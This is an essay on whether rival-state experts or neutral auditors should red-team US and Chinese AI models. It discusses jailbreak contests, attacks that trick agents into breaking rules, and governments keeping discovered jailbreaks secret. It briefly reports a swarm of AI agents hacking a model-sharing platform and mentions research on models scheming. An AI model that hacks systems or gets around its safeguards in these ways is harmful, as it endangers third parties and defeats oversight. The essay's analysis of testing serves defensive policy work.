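# Rival-State Experts and Neutral Auditors as Adversarial Testers of AI Models

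## What does it mean for a rival or a neutral to attack-test a state's AI model?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model to find harmful abilities, unsafe behaviour or safeguards that fail. A red-teamer might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen, or give a software agent a task and watch whether it breaks the limits its developer set. AI companies red-team their own models before release, and government institutes in the United States and Britain do this work too. So far, testers and developers have mostly been on reasonable terms. The task changes when a foreign government wants the answer and distrusts both the developer and the state behind it.

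The United States and China are the obvious case. Each has reason to worry about the other's models, since people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, wherever it was built (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Neither government is likely to take the other's word that a new model is safe, so somebody other than the developer has to attack the model and report back.

The host is the state whose model is being tested, together with its AI companies, and the rival is the distrustful state. When Washington wants assurance about a Chinese model, China is the host and the United States is the rival. For an American model, the roles are reversed. The rival can send its own experts, who are its nationals and answer to it, or both states can accept a neutral auditor, who answers to neither of them.

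Governments might want such proof because restraint puts a state at a disadvantage if its rival does not practise it too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. One of its example rules would require developers to test each new frontier model for how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to address it and show through further tests that it had done so before deploying the model on a large scale. Such a rule would depend on the quality of the tests, and the two states would have to agree on who runs them.

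### What a tester does and what a clean report is worth

The two common ways of examining a model are evaluation and red-teaming. An evaluation measures performance on a set task, such as a bank of exam questions or a simulated computer network. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluations as putting numbers on a model's abilities and safety, while red-teamers are often told to "think like a bad actor". An evaluation gives roughly the same result whoever runs it, provided they run it properly. The results of red-teaming depend far more on what the tester thinks to try and how long they keep trying, so the choice of tester matters more.

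A tester who finds a serious fault can usually show it to others, who can repeat the attack. A clean report, which states that the tester looked for disqualifying faults and found none, is harder to assess. Its value depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that the tester finds a disqualifying fault if the model has one.

How much a clean report should reassure a state depends on the tester's detection rate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Washington believes there is a 30% chance that a Chinese model has a disqualifying fault, so that 30 out of 100 such models would be faulty. A tester with a detection rate of 90% would catch 27 and miss 3. It would give clean reports to those 3 and to the 70 sound models, so about 4% of its clean reports would be wrong. At a detection rate of 50%, about 18% would be wrong. At 10%, the figure would be 28%, and Washington would have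 learned almost nothing. If *p* is the chance of a fault before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the chance that a fault remains after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). This formula assumes that the tester is honest and never condemns a sound model, and either assumption could fail when the tester is a rival.

No tester achieves a 100% detection rate. Shoker and colleagues warn that both red-teaming and evaluations give only a partial view of a model, because the largest models have trillions of parameters and people cannot prompt them for long enough to bring out everything they can do. They were writing about human testers in early 2024. Software that generates attacks automatically can try many more prompts, but it still cannot cover all possible inputs.

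The tester's level of access also affects the rate. Black-box testers can only send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary customer does. White-box testers can also examine the model's internals, above all its weights, the numbers set during training. They can look for signs that the model is concealing an ability, or retrain a copy to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. This access also brings them much closer to the weights, which the host most wants to keep to itself.

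American and Chinese experts have unequal access to each other's models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models, so American experts can download them and attack them with white-box access, without anyone's permission. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret, which leaves Chinese experts with black-box access at best. The question of whom to admit therefore matters most for models that a host has not released, whichever country built them.

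A tester also needs to know that the model being tested is the one in use, since a host could hand over a tamer copy. For Baker and colleagues, much of the verification problem is identifying which models, data and code a state really used, so that someone can run the desired tests on them. Most of their paper covers ways to do this, from security features built into chips to interviews with staff. A rival and a neutral would both depend on such methods, so this difficulty alone gives neither much advantage.

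### Four grounds of comparison

The choice between a rival's experts and a neutral auditor comes down to four things.

- How hard and how well the tester looks. Motive, skill, time and inside knowledge all feed into the detection rate, and a tester can be strong in one and weak in another.
- Who believes the report. A clean report is of little use to Washington if Washington does not trust whoever wrote it. A damning one from American testers may convince Washington and nobody else.
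- What leaks. Testers learn things about a model that the host would rather keep, and even black-box access carries some risk. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and outputs are exactly what a black-box tester collects. Three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models in September 2026, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*; China called the charge "groundless".
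- Whom the host will admit. The best tester in the world finds nothing if the host keeps it out. States have faced a similar decision over arms inspectors for decades.

The last of these is a current problem for the United States as well as China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the two countries' September 2026 summit, describes an order under US export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic. The stated worry was that foreign adversaries and others would "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. A Chinese red team in the United States would consist of foreign nationals trying to jailbreak an American model, so the US government would have to allow, for the test, what the order was meant to prevent.

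Baker and colleagues briefly discuss whether the verifier should be bilateral or a third party. They reason that a host can more easily trust a third party's good faith, but that third parties may take longer to set up, may be less effective, and lack the intelligence that major states gather.

Those drawbacks apply to red-teaming. Setting up a new international body could take years, and developers release new models every few months. American intelligence agencies might know that a Chinese laboratory had seen a worrying result in its own tests and kept quiet about it. American testers would then know what to test for, while a neutral would have to guess unless Washington shared what it knew. A neutral does have an advantage in good faith, but with the host. China may well believe that a neutral has not come to spy, yet the United States, which asked for the test, might not believe the neutral's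 clean report. Baker and colleagues are also considering verifiers for AI agreements in general, including the monitoring of chips and data centres, where much of the work is measurement. Red-teaming depends more on the tester's drive and cunning, so a gap in effectiveness between rival and neutral could matter more there than in verification generally.

### An early proposal for joint red-teaming

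The idea that rival states might red-team each other's AI models was in print by March 2024. Shoker and colleagues, two of them then at OpenAI and two at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it as a confidence-building measure for military AI. States used these voluntary, non-binding measures, such as giving notice of missile launches, during the Cold War to make each other's behaviour easier to predict. Shoker and colleagues argued that without some empirical testing, governments could bluff about their AI or exaggerate what it can do. They suggested that states hold private bilateral or multilateral red-teaming exercises, much like the war games that diplomats already play, where participants would observe a model's behaviour directly in a controlled setting. If the states came to trust each other enough, they might later exchange the prompts their red teams had used and questionnaires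 about their data sets.

Even allies hesitate to share the design behind a military capability, but a host might agree to red-teaming because it can show testers what a model does without revealing much about how it was built. Shoker and colleagues cite the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, where several AI companies let the public attack their models, as evidence that developers accept this trade-off. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the companies were opening their models to a mostly friendly crowd at home, with the White House as a partner, and nobody there was working for a foreign intelligence service. The later distillation dispute has also made outputs themselves seem worth guarding.

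The proposal also falls short of a test that a distrustful government could rely on. In a confidence-building exercise, the host can set the conditions and withdraw when it likes, and the visitors come partly to be reassured. A rival that wants a high detection rate would ask for more time, more freedom, and probably the unreleased version of the model. Still, the 2024 article includes the essential step of letting the other side's people attack the model themselves.

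Two months after it appeared, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI. Little came of them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who hoped to get export controls on advanced chips lifted. Asia Society thinks the Geneva talks badly lacked technical expertise, and blames the channel's collapse after the change of US administration on its reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff. On either account, the delegations could not have planned a red-teaming exercise together. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but direct talks on AI safety then stopped until 2026.

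### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

Talks resumed when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). China's commerce ministry later said that the first session had taken place as part of the September trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The negotiators left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), the subject that had divided the two sides in Geneva.

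The presidents endorsed both ideas at their Washington summit later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two governments' nearly matching texts. Both provide for a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due in November. The American text calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text provides for one country to test the other's models.

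Unlike testing, the incident channel relies on the host to report on itself after something has gone wrong, and the rival must decide whether to believe it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent's view that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models causes a serious incident. It adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Lim and Kok report an incident that might qualify: in July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Had the target been a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Shoker and colleagues noted in 2024 that a government's claim of malfunction is more credible if it had already disclosed the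 fault behind the incident. Prior testing by the other side could also make such a claim more credible, so the channel would probably work better with mutual testing than without it.

The later autumn meetings added no testing. On 10 November the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said the two countries had held conversations "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not got into defining them. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military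 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Red-teaming a model would not show whether a state was keeping that promise, which is about how its armed forces use AI.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue went ahead. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still carried a caption describing the round as set for that month. The piece suggests that the two sides could next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

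If the governments agreed to test each other's models, they would next have to find people to do it. According to Asia Society, the bodies in both countries with the most skill at testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the skill. The most experienced American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests companies' models under voluntary arrangements and cannot block a release. Part of the US Energy Department has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024, so the United States has some experience attacking models under tight secrecy, though only American models. China has no equivalent body with clear authority. Asia Society expects a looser set of arrangements to emerge over one to two years, possibly including "technical evaluation channels between expert bodies", and mutual red-teaming would most naturally begin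 in those channels.

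## Does a rival try harder than a neutral to find faults?

The usual argument for letting a rival's experts test a model is that their motives make them more thorough. If a Chinese model has a dangerous fault and nobody notices, Americans may suffer, so American testers have good reason to look hard. A neutral auditor has less to lose and may settle for a routine check. The argument has two premises: a rival searches harder than a neutral because it bears the danger of a missed fault, and harder searching finds more faults.

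Danger to a rival country gives its government a strong reason to look for faults, but gives each individual tester a much weaker one. An American red-teamer on a government salary shares the danger with more than 300 million other people and earns the same whether or not they find a fault. Patriotism and ambition may make up for this, but the US government still has to motivate its own testers, much as it would have to motivate a neutral. The neutral's country may also be in danger, since an engineered pathogen would spread across borders. The gap in motive is probably widest for faults that threaten the rival in particular, such as a model helping someone break into the American power grid.

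### When extra effort pays

A simple calculation shows how strong the motive has to be. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that the host's model has a disqualifying fault. A routine test detects such a fault with probability 0.3, and a tester who works harder can raise that to 0.6 at an extra cost of 2 units. The extra work makes a difference only if the model has a fault that the careful test finds and the routine test would have missed. The chance of that is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3), or 0.09. If a discovery is worth *V* to the tester, the extra work is worthwhile when 0.09*V* is more than 2, so *V* must be above about 22.

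A rival government might expect a missed fault to cost it 100 units. If reporting the fault would get it repaired, the extra effort brings an average gain of 9 units and costs 2, so the government should make it. A neutral auditor on a flat fee gains nothing from finding a fault and saves 2 units by doing only the routine test. Reputation could give the auditor a reason to make the extra effort if missed faults later come to light and cost it future work worth at least 22 units.

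A bounty could also supply the difference. If whoever commissions the test offers slightly more than 22 units for a disqualifying fault, the neutral will test carefully. A careful tester finds a fault 18% of the time, so the average payout is about 4 units. Half covers the effort, and the other half pays for faults a routine test would have found anyway. The bounty lowers the chance that a fault remains after a clean report from about 23% to 15%.

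These thresholds rise as models get safer. If the chance of a fault is only 5%, a discovery must be worth about 133 units for the same effort to be worthwhile. Returns also diminish. If another 2 units of work would raise the detection rate only from 0.6 to 0.7, a discovery must be worth about 67 units even if the chance of a fault is still 30%. The motivation argument is strongest in these cases, because a rival that fears a catastrophe may keep searching long after a hired tester has sensibly stopped, unless somebody keeps raising the tester's reward.

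### What prize contests show about effort

Public red-teaming contests give some evidence on both premises because they pay testers with no national stake in the result for finding faults. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for leading AI developers, ran a large contest in March and April 2025, sponsored mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the contest, reports almost 2,000 entrants. According to Gray Swan (2025), they made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules and succeeded about 62,000 times. The company paid $171,800 to 161 winners, or less than $3 per success, and no one in the top ten won more than $9,300.

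*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, smaller contest on the same platform, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model at least once. For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

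However, many successful attacks may exploit the same weakness, so the share of tasks on which anyone succeeded is a better guide to the detection rate than the number of successful attacks. Contestants beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 of the tasks that counted. They made 12,000 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded on 13 of those tasks. If there was a disqualifying fault in one of the other 24, they did not find it.

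Repetition also helps more when the tester already has attacks that work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a replay of attacks that had succeeded in the earlier contest. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of tasks with one try per task, and most models did so on nearly all tasks with ten tries. A team starting without such attacks should not expect to do as well.

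Skill seems to matter at least as much as hours. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked on several models and tasks with only small changes, and in four of the five, every example came from a single contestant. A testing team without those four people might have worked just as long and missed a good deal. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. A neutral body could recruit such people from anywhere, while a rival that insists on its own nationals has fewer to choose from. The rival may still have the advantage where testing requires secret knowledge, such as checking whether a model can help someone build nuclear weapons.

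Payments for finding faults have been rising, as the model would predict. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 contestants could usually defeat even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacks on newer systems take more technical expertise, and Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to make them. The company's contest in October 2026 offered $300,000, its largest sum yet. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats its whole set of biological-safety questions. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the top payout in OpenAI's separate security programme had reached $172,000 by November.

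A prize can also fail to hold people's attention. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest to trick an AI agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden payments. The hardest level carried $5,000 of the $6,500 in prizes, and nobody won it. The event ran from March to August, but 97.7% of the 4,371 attacks that *APort Vault* analyses came in the first week. The agent may have been sound at that level, or most people may have decided that $5,000 was not worth more of their time. An unclaimed bounty, like any report that finds no faults, is weak evidence that a system is sound unless someone skilled kept trying to break it.

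These contests show that money can make people with no stake in the outcome search hard, at least for fairly common faults. They provide less evidence about the rare faults that would most worry a distrustful government, some of which only specialists could recognise. Many sponsors were the companies whose models were under attack, and an auditor paid by the party it audits has a conflict of interest.

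### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral

Economists have a different argument for partisan testers, which does not require the testers to care about the danger. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that when there is evidence to find on both sides of a question, a decision-maker can pay less by hiring two people to argue one side each than by hiring one person to investigate both.

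Applied to an AI model, their set-up would have an authority choose between banning the model, releasing it freely and taking a middle course, such as restricted release. Evidence of a serious fault would favour a ban, and evidence of strong safeguards would favour free release. If neither kind turns up, or both do, the authority takes the middle course. Looking for either kind costs 2 units and succeeds a quarter of the time. The authority can base payment only on the decision it reaches, not directly on the evidence.

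Suppose the authority hires one neutral. It pays only when it bans or frees the model, because the middle course is the result when the neutral does nothing, and paying for it would reward idleness. A neutral who searches for one kind of evidence brings about a paid decision 25% of the time. Searching for both kinds raises this only to 37.5%, because they sometimes cancel out. The second search adds 12.5 percentage points and takes 2 units of work, so the reward must be at least 16 units to justify it. At a reward of 16, the average payout is 6 units for 4 units of work.

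Now suppose the authority hires one partisan to look for faults and another to look for safeguards, and pays each only when its side wins. Each wins when it finds something and its opponent does not, which happens 18.75% of the time. A reward of about 10.7 units is enough to make each partisan search, and the average payout to the two together is 4 units, which equals the cost of their work. The neutral costs more because its discovery on one side can spoil its discovery on the other, while each partisan searches only one side. In general, if each search succeeds with probability *x* and costs *K*, the neutral needs a reward of *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)] and each partisan needs *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)]. Once *x* reaches one half, no reward will make the neutral search both sides.

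The result depends on the authority paying according to its decision rather than for each piece of evidence. That arrangement suits a policy debate, where a judge can seldom put a price on each argument, better than red-teaming, where a tester can usually demonstrate a fault and others can reproduce it. In red-teaming, the authority could instead pay the neutral 8 units for each piece of evidence, whichever side it favoured, and the average bill would fall to 4, the same as for the partisans. Paying this way for evidence that a model is safe is harder, so partisans may keep some of their advantage there. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the theory to contracts that pay for the information provided, also concludes that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. One natural reason is that people who already want an outcome will work towards it for less.

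Dewatripont and Tirole's theory also assumes two partisans and a separate decision-maker. If American experts attack a Chinese model, its developers can act as the opposing partisans, since they have a strong incentive to present evidence that it is safe. But a bilateral agreement may not provide a third party to weigh the evidence, in which case the American government would be both advocate and judge. The theory therefore supports a hearing in which both states present evidence to a third party much more than it supports testing by a rival alone.

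Other models disagree about how far partisanship helps. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample, and finds that neither does better in all cases. Red-teaming is a search for a model's worst behaviour, so a tester who brings only the most damaging examples is doing the job properly, provided someone else considers how often such behaviour would occur. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* finds that hearing both parties is strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are, which again supports having two opposed parties and an arbitrator.

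### What experiments show

Laboratory studies usually compare an adversarial procedure, in which the parties bring out the facts, with an inquisitorial one, in which a neutral does. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in which volunteers acted out a dispute where one side knew something damaging to its own case. The judge's questioning in the inquisitorial version brought out the hidden fact more often when the opponent had no clue to it, but the parties' questioning in the adversarial version did better when the opponent had some clue.

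This fits the case for rival testers quite closely. A tip from American intelligence would be such a clue, and American experts would probably make good use of it. Without one, their motive may not put them ahead of a competent neutral. The volunteers had to get a fact out of a person in a mock dispute, however, which is very different from attacking an AI model. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag 2003) reports that people in such experiments invariably choose adversarial procedures when given a choice, whatever system they know from home, but this preference doesn't show which procedure finds more.

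Motive can also change how experts judge the same evidence. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score real sex offenders' risk from their files. The researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent their side, then scored the same main files as everyone else.

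Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports an average gap of about three points on a widely used psychopathy checklist. In research settings, two experts usually score the same person within two points of each other. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary variation should produce a gap like that in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest effects were about 0.85 of a standard deviation, which is large given that the experts received only a short talk and $400. Experience made no difference. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert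 showed the bias.

*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* raises the problem that lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way. Earlier studies of real court cases therefore could not show whether working for one side biases an expert. Murrie and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning each expert to a side. A rival's red team could be biased both by selection and by working for a side, since its government would pick the members and they would probably have had years to absorb its view, rather than the experiment's 15 minutes.

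The experiment did not measure effort and had no neutral group, so it cannot show that prosecution experts search less well or that neutrals score more accurately. It is relevant to how AI testers judge the faults they find. A tester can demonstrate that a model answered a forbidden question about a pathogen, but whether the answer would help someone make a weapon is a matter of opinion, and a rival's experts may sincerely rate it as more dangerous than others would. In the experiment, the gap between the two sides was smaller on a second, more standardised risk scale, so the two states could probably reduce this kind of bias by agreeing before the test on what would count as a disqualifying fault.

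A recent German experiment included a neutral group. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of an ambiguous abuse case. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had asked for an opinion. Average ratings of the alleged victim's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups. But in choosing which evidence to emphasise, participants working for the defence relied significantly more on points against the alleged victim than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. The neutral group, working for the court, fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

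Half of the participants also used a structured method from intelligence analysis, which required them to check each piece of evidence against several explanations. The method had no measurable effect on the bias. The sample was smaller than Otzipka and Volbert had planned, and more than half of the participants were students, so the results are weak evidence either way. Still, they suggest that allegiance does not always change a verdict and that a checklist may not remove the bias.

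A simpler safeguard is to hide the models' names, as the organisers did in both of Gray Swan's red-teaming contests described above, so that contestants don't know whose product they are attacking. A rival's experts could rarely work blind, since they would know which country's models they had come to test. A neutral could attack American and Chinese models side by side without knowing which was which, at least until a model's style or language revealed its origin.

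### When a rival keeps what it finds

The motivation argument assumes that a rival will report any fault it finds, but sometimes the rival would benefit more from keeping the fault secret. A method that makes a Chinese model ignore its safeguards could be useful to an American intelligence agency, especially if Chinese ministries or armed forces used the same model. If the agency reported the method, the Chinese developer would fix the model and the agency would lose its advantage.

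In the United States, officials from several agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in ordinary software or withhold it for intelligence or other operations. Governments have no obvious reason to be more willing to disclose flaws in a foreign AI model.

In the effort model, a rival searches hard if a discovery is valuable to it, whether the value comes from repair or from use. Suppose that it reaches the detection rate of 0.6 but keeps half of its discoveries. Only 0.3 of the faults would then come to the host's attention, no more than from a neutral who did the routine test. The rival would know more than its report admitted, and the host would go on using a faulty model. (What concealment does to other people's belief in the report is a separate matter.)

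A rival's temptation to keep a fault secret depends on the fault. If a model would help any terrorist make a pathogen, the rival is in danger until the fault is fixed, so it has good reason to report it. The same is true if a model might escape its developer's control. A weakness that lets a skilled attacker take over the host's own AI agents is much more tempting to keep secret because it mainly endangers the host, though the rival would also have to consider how soon somebody else might find it. So rival testers are probably most reliable on the catastrophic dangers that both states share, which are also the dangers an agreement would most likely cover.

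The United States has tested a rival's models and announced what it found. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the American testing centre CAISI, mentions the centre's own evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged easier to hijack than leading American ones. The United States had little to lose by publishing this, and it may have helped American companies sell their products, so we cannot infer what the centre would do with a weakness that was more useful as a secret. The results divided less clearly by country in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. DeepSeek's model failed on every task it faced, but so did the American model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate of successful attacks of all 13 models.

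The organisers of that contest gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on models with published weights, and gave the complete set to the British and American government institutes. The contest included models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, so two Western governments now hold working attacks on Chinese models. The organisers also published 95 attacks on one of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen, after finding that they did not work on any model with secret weights. They shared the data to support research on defences, and nothing suggests that either government has misused it. But although no rival state ran the contest, it still gave China's rivals knowledge of weaknesses in Chinese models, and a neutral auditor could do the same unless its rules prevented it.

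Individual testers can also hold back discoveries. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can take OpenAI's $50,000 reward or look for a higher bidder, possibly an intelligence agency. OpenAI makes participants in its reward programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, which gives it some leverage over them, but it would have much less over a foreign official.

The host's best protection is to run the test on its own computers and record everything. If a Chinese laboratory kept every prompt and answer, American testers could not easily hide a successful attack, because the laboratory could search the records. But the testers could still notice a promising lead and wait to pursue it at home once the model was on sale. If the model's weights were already public, they would not need to visit, and the host would have no record of what they found.

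## Who could serve as a neutral auditor, and what keeps one independent?

A neutral auditor has no armed forces or intelligence agency that could use a jailbreak, so it has less reason than a rival to keep it secret. But people use "neutral" to mean three different things, and an auditor can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

- No national allegiance to either side. Neither the host nor the rival can give the auditor orders or appeal to its patriotism.
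- No financial dependence on the host. A damning report does not cost the auditor its income.
- Freedom to publish. The host cannot suppress or rewrite what the auditor finds.

A Swiss company paid by a Chinese developer to test its model owes nothing to the U.S. or Chinese government, but it depends on the developer's money. An American charity may refuse all money from AI companies and still be unacceptable to the Chinese government. U.S. officials seeking assurance about a Chinese model will probably worry most about who pays the auditor and who edits the report, while Chinese officials will worry about the auditor's loyalties.

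Freedom to publish can also matter less between states than between a company and the public, because the rival state needs the full findings but the public may not. A host might let an auditor send an uncensored report to a small committee from both governments even if it would never let the auditor publish it.

### What auditors may see and publish today

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. In October the company announced that it had begun with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it shows the material to outsiders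 and lets them publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

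Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of the evidence behind an audit. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks holding some fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR was free to publish its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the estimate on trust, which a rival government would find hard to accept.

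OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internals.

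Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that, for six weeks from early December, gives Transluce's staff access to a handful of models, including at least one internal to OpenAI. They can also read the reasoning the models write out before answering. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member, decides on any request for further access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

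Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would defeat most of the purpose of a test between states, which would mainly concern unreleased models. Under the agreement, however, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and it can take disputes there too. A treaty could give the committee's role to a body on which both states sit.

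Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell its readers so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right to explain the limits on its work as essential to the agreement. This helps because readers who know that OpenAI withheld something can trust the report less, though they still don't learn what was missing.

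Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Yet Amodei had said the month before that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving the reports of new evaluators.

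Another person told Reuters that the information a laboratory values most can be the same information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. That problem would be harder between the United States and China, because OpenAI is protecting its position against a few competitors, while a host state would also be protecting its national security.

### How neutral the candidates are

Among private evaluators, METR has the best claim to financial independence. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR is less clearly independent of the people it examines. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some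 of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

The last objection applies to almost every current evaluator, because they get access only by invitation. Even an auditor that takes no fee may soften a report to be invited back. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on companies' most capable internal models, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

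Other private evaluators have closer commercial ties to AI companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire deserves some credit for refusing, but an auditor that might later sell itself to a company it audits has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

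None of these organisations would look neutral to the Chinese government. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are based in California, and Apollo was founded in London. The American government could order the Californian organisations to hand over what they knew, or forbid them to share it with China.

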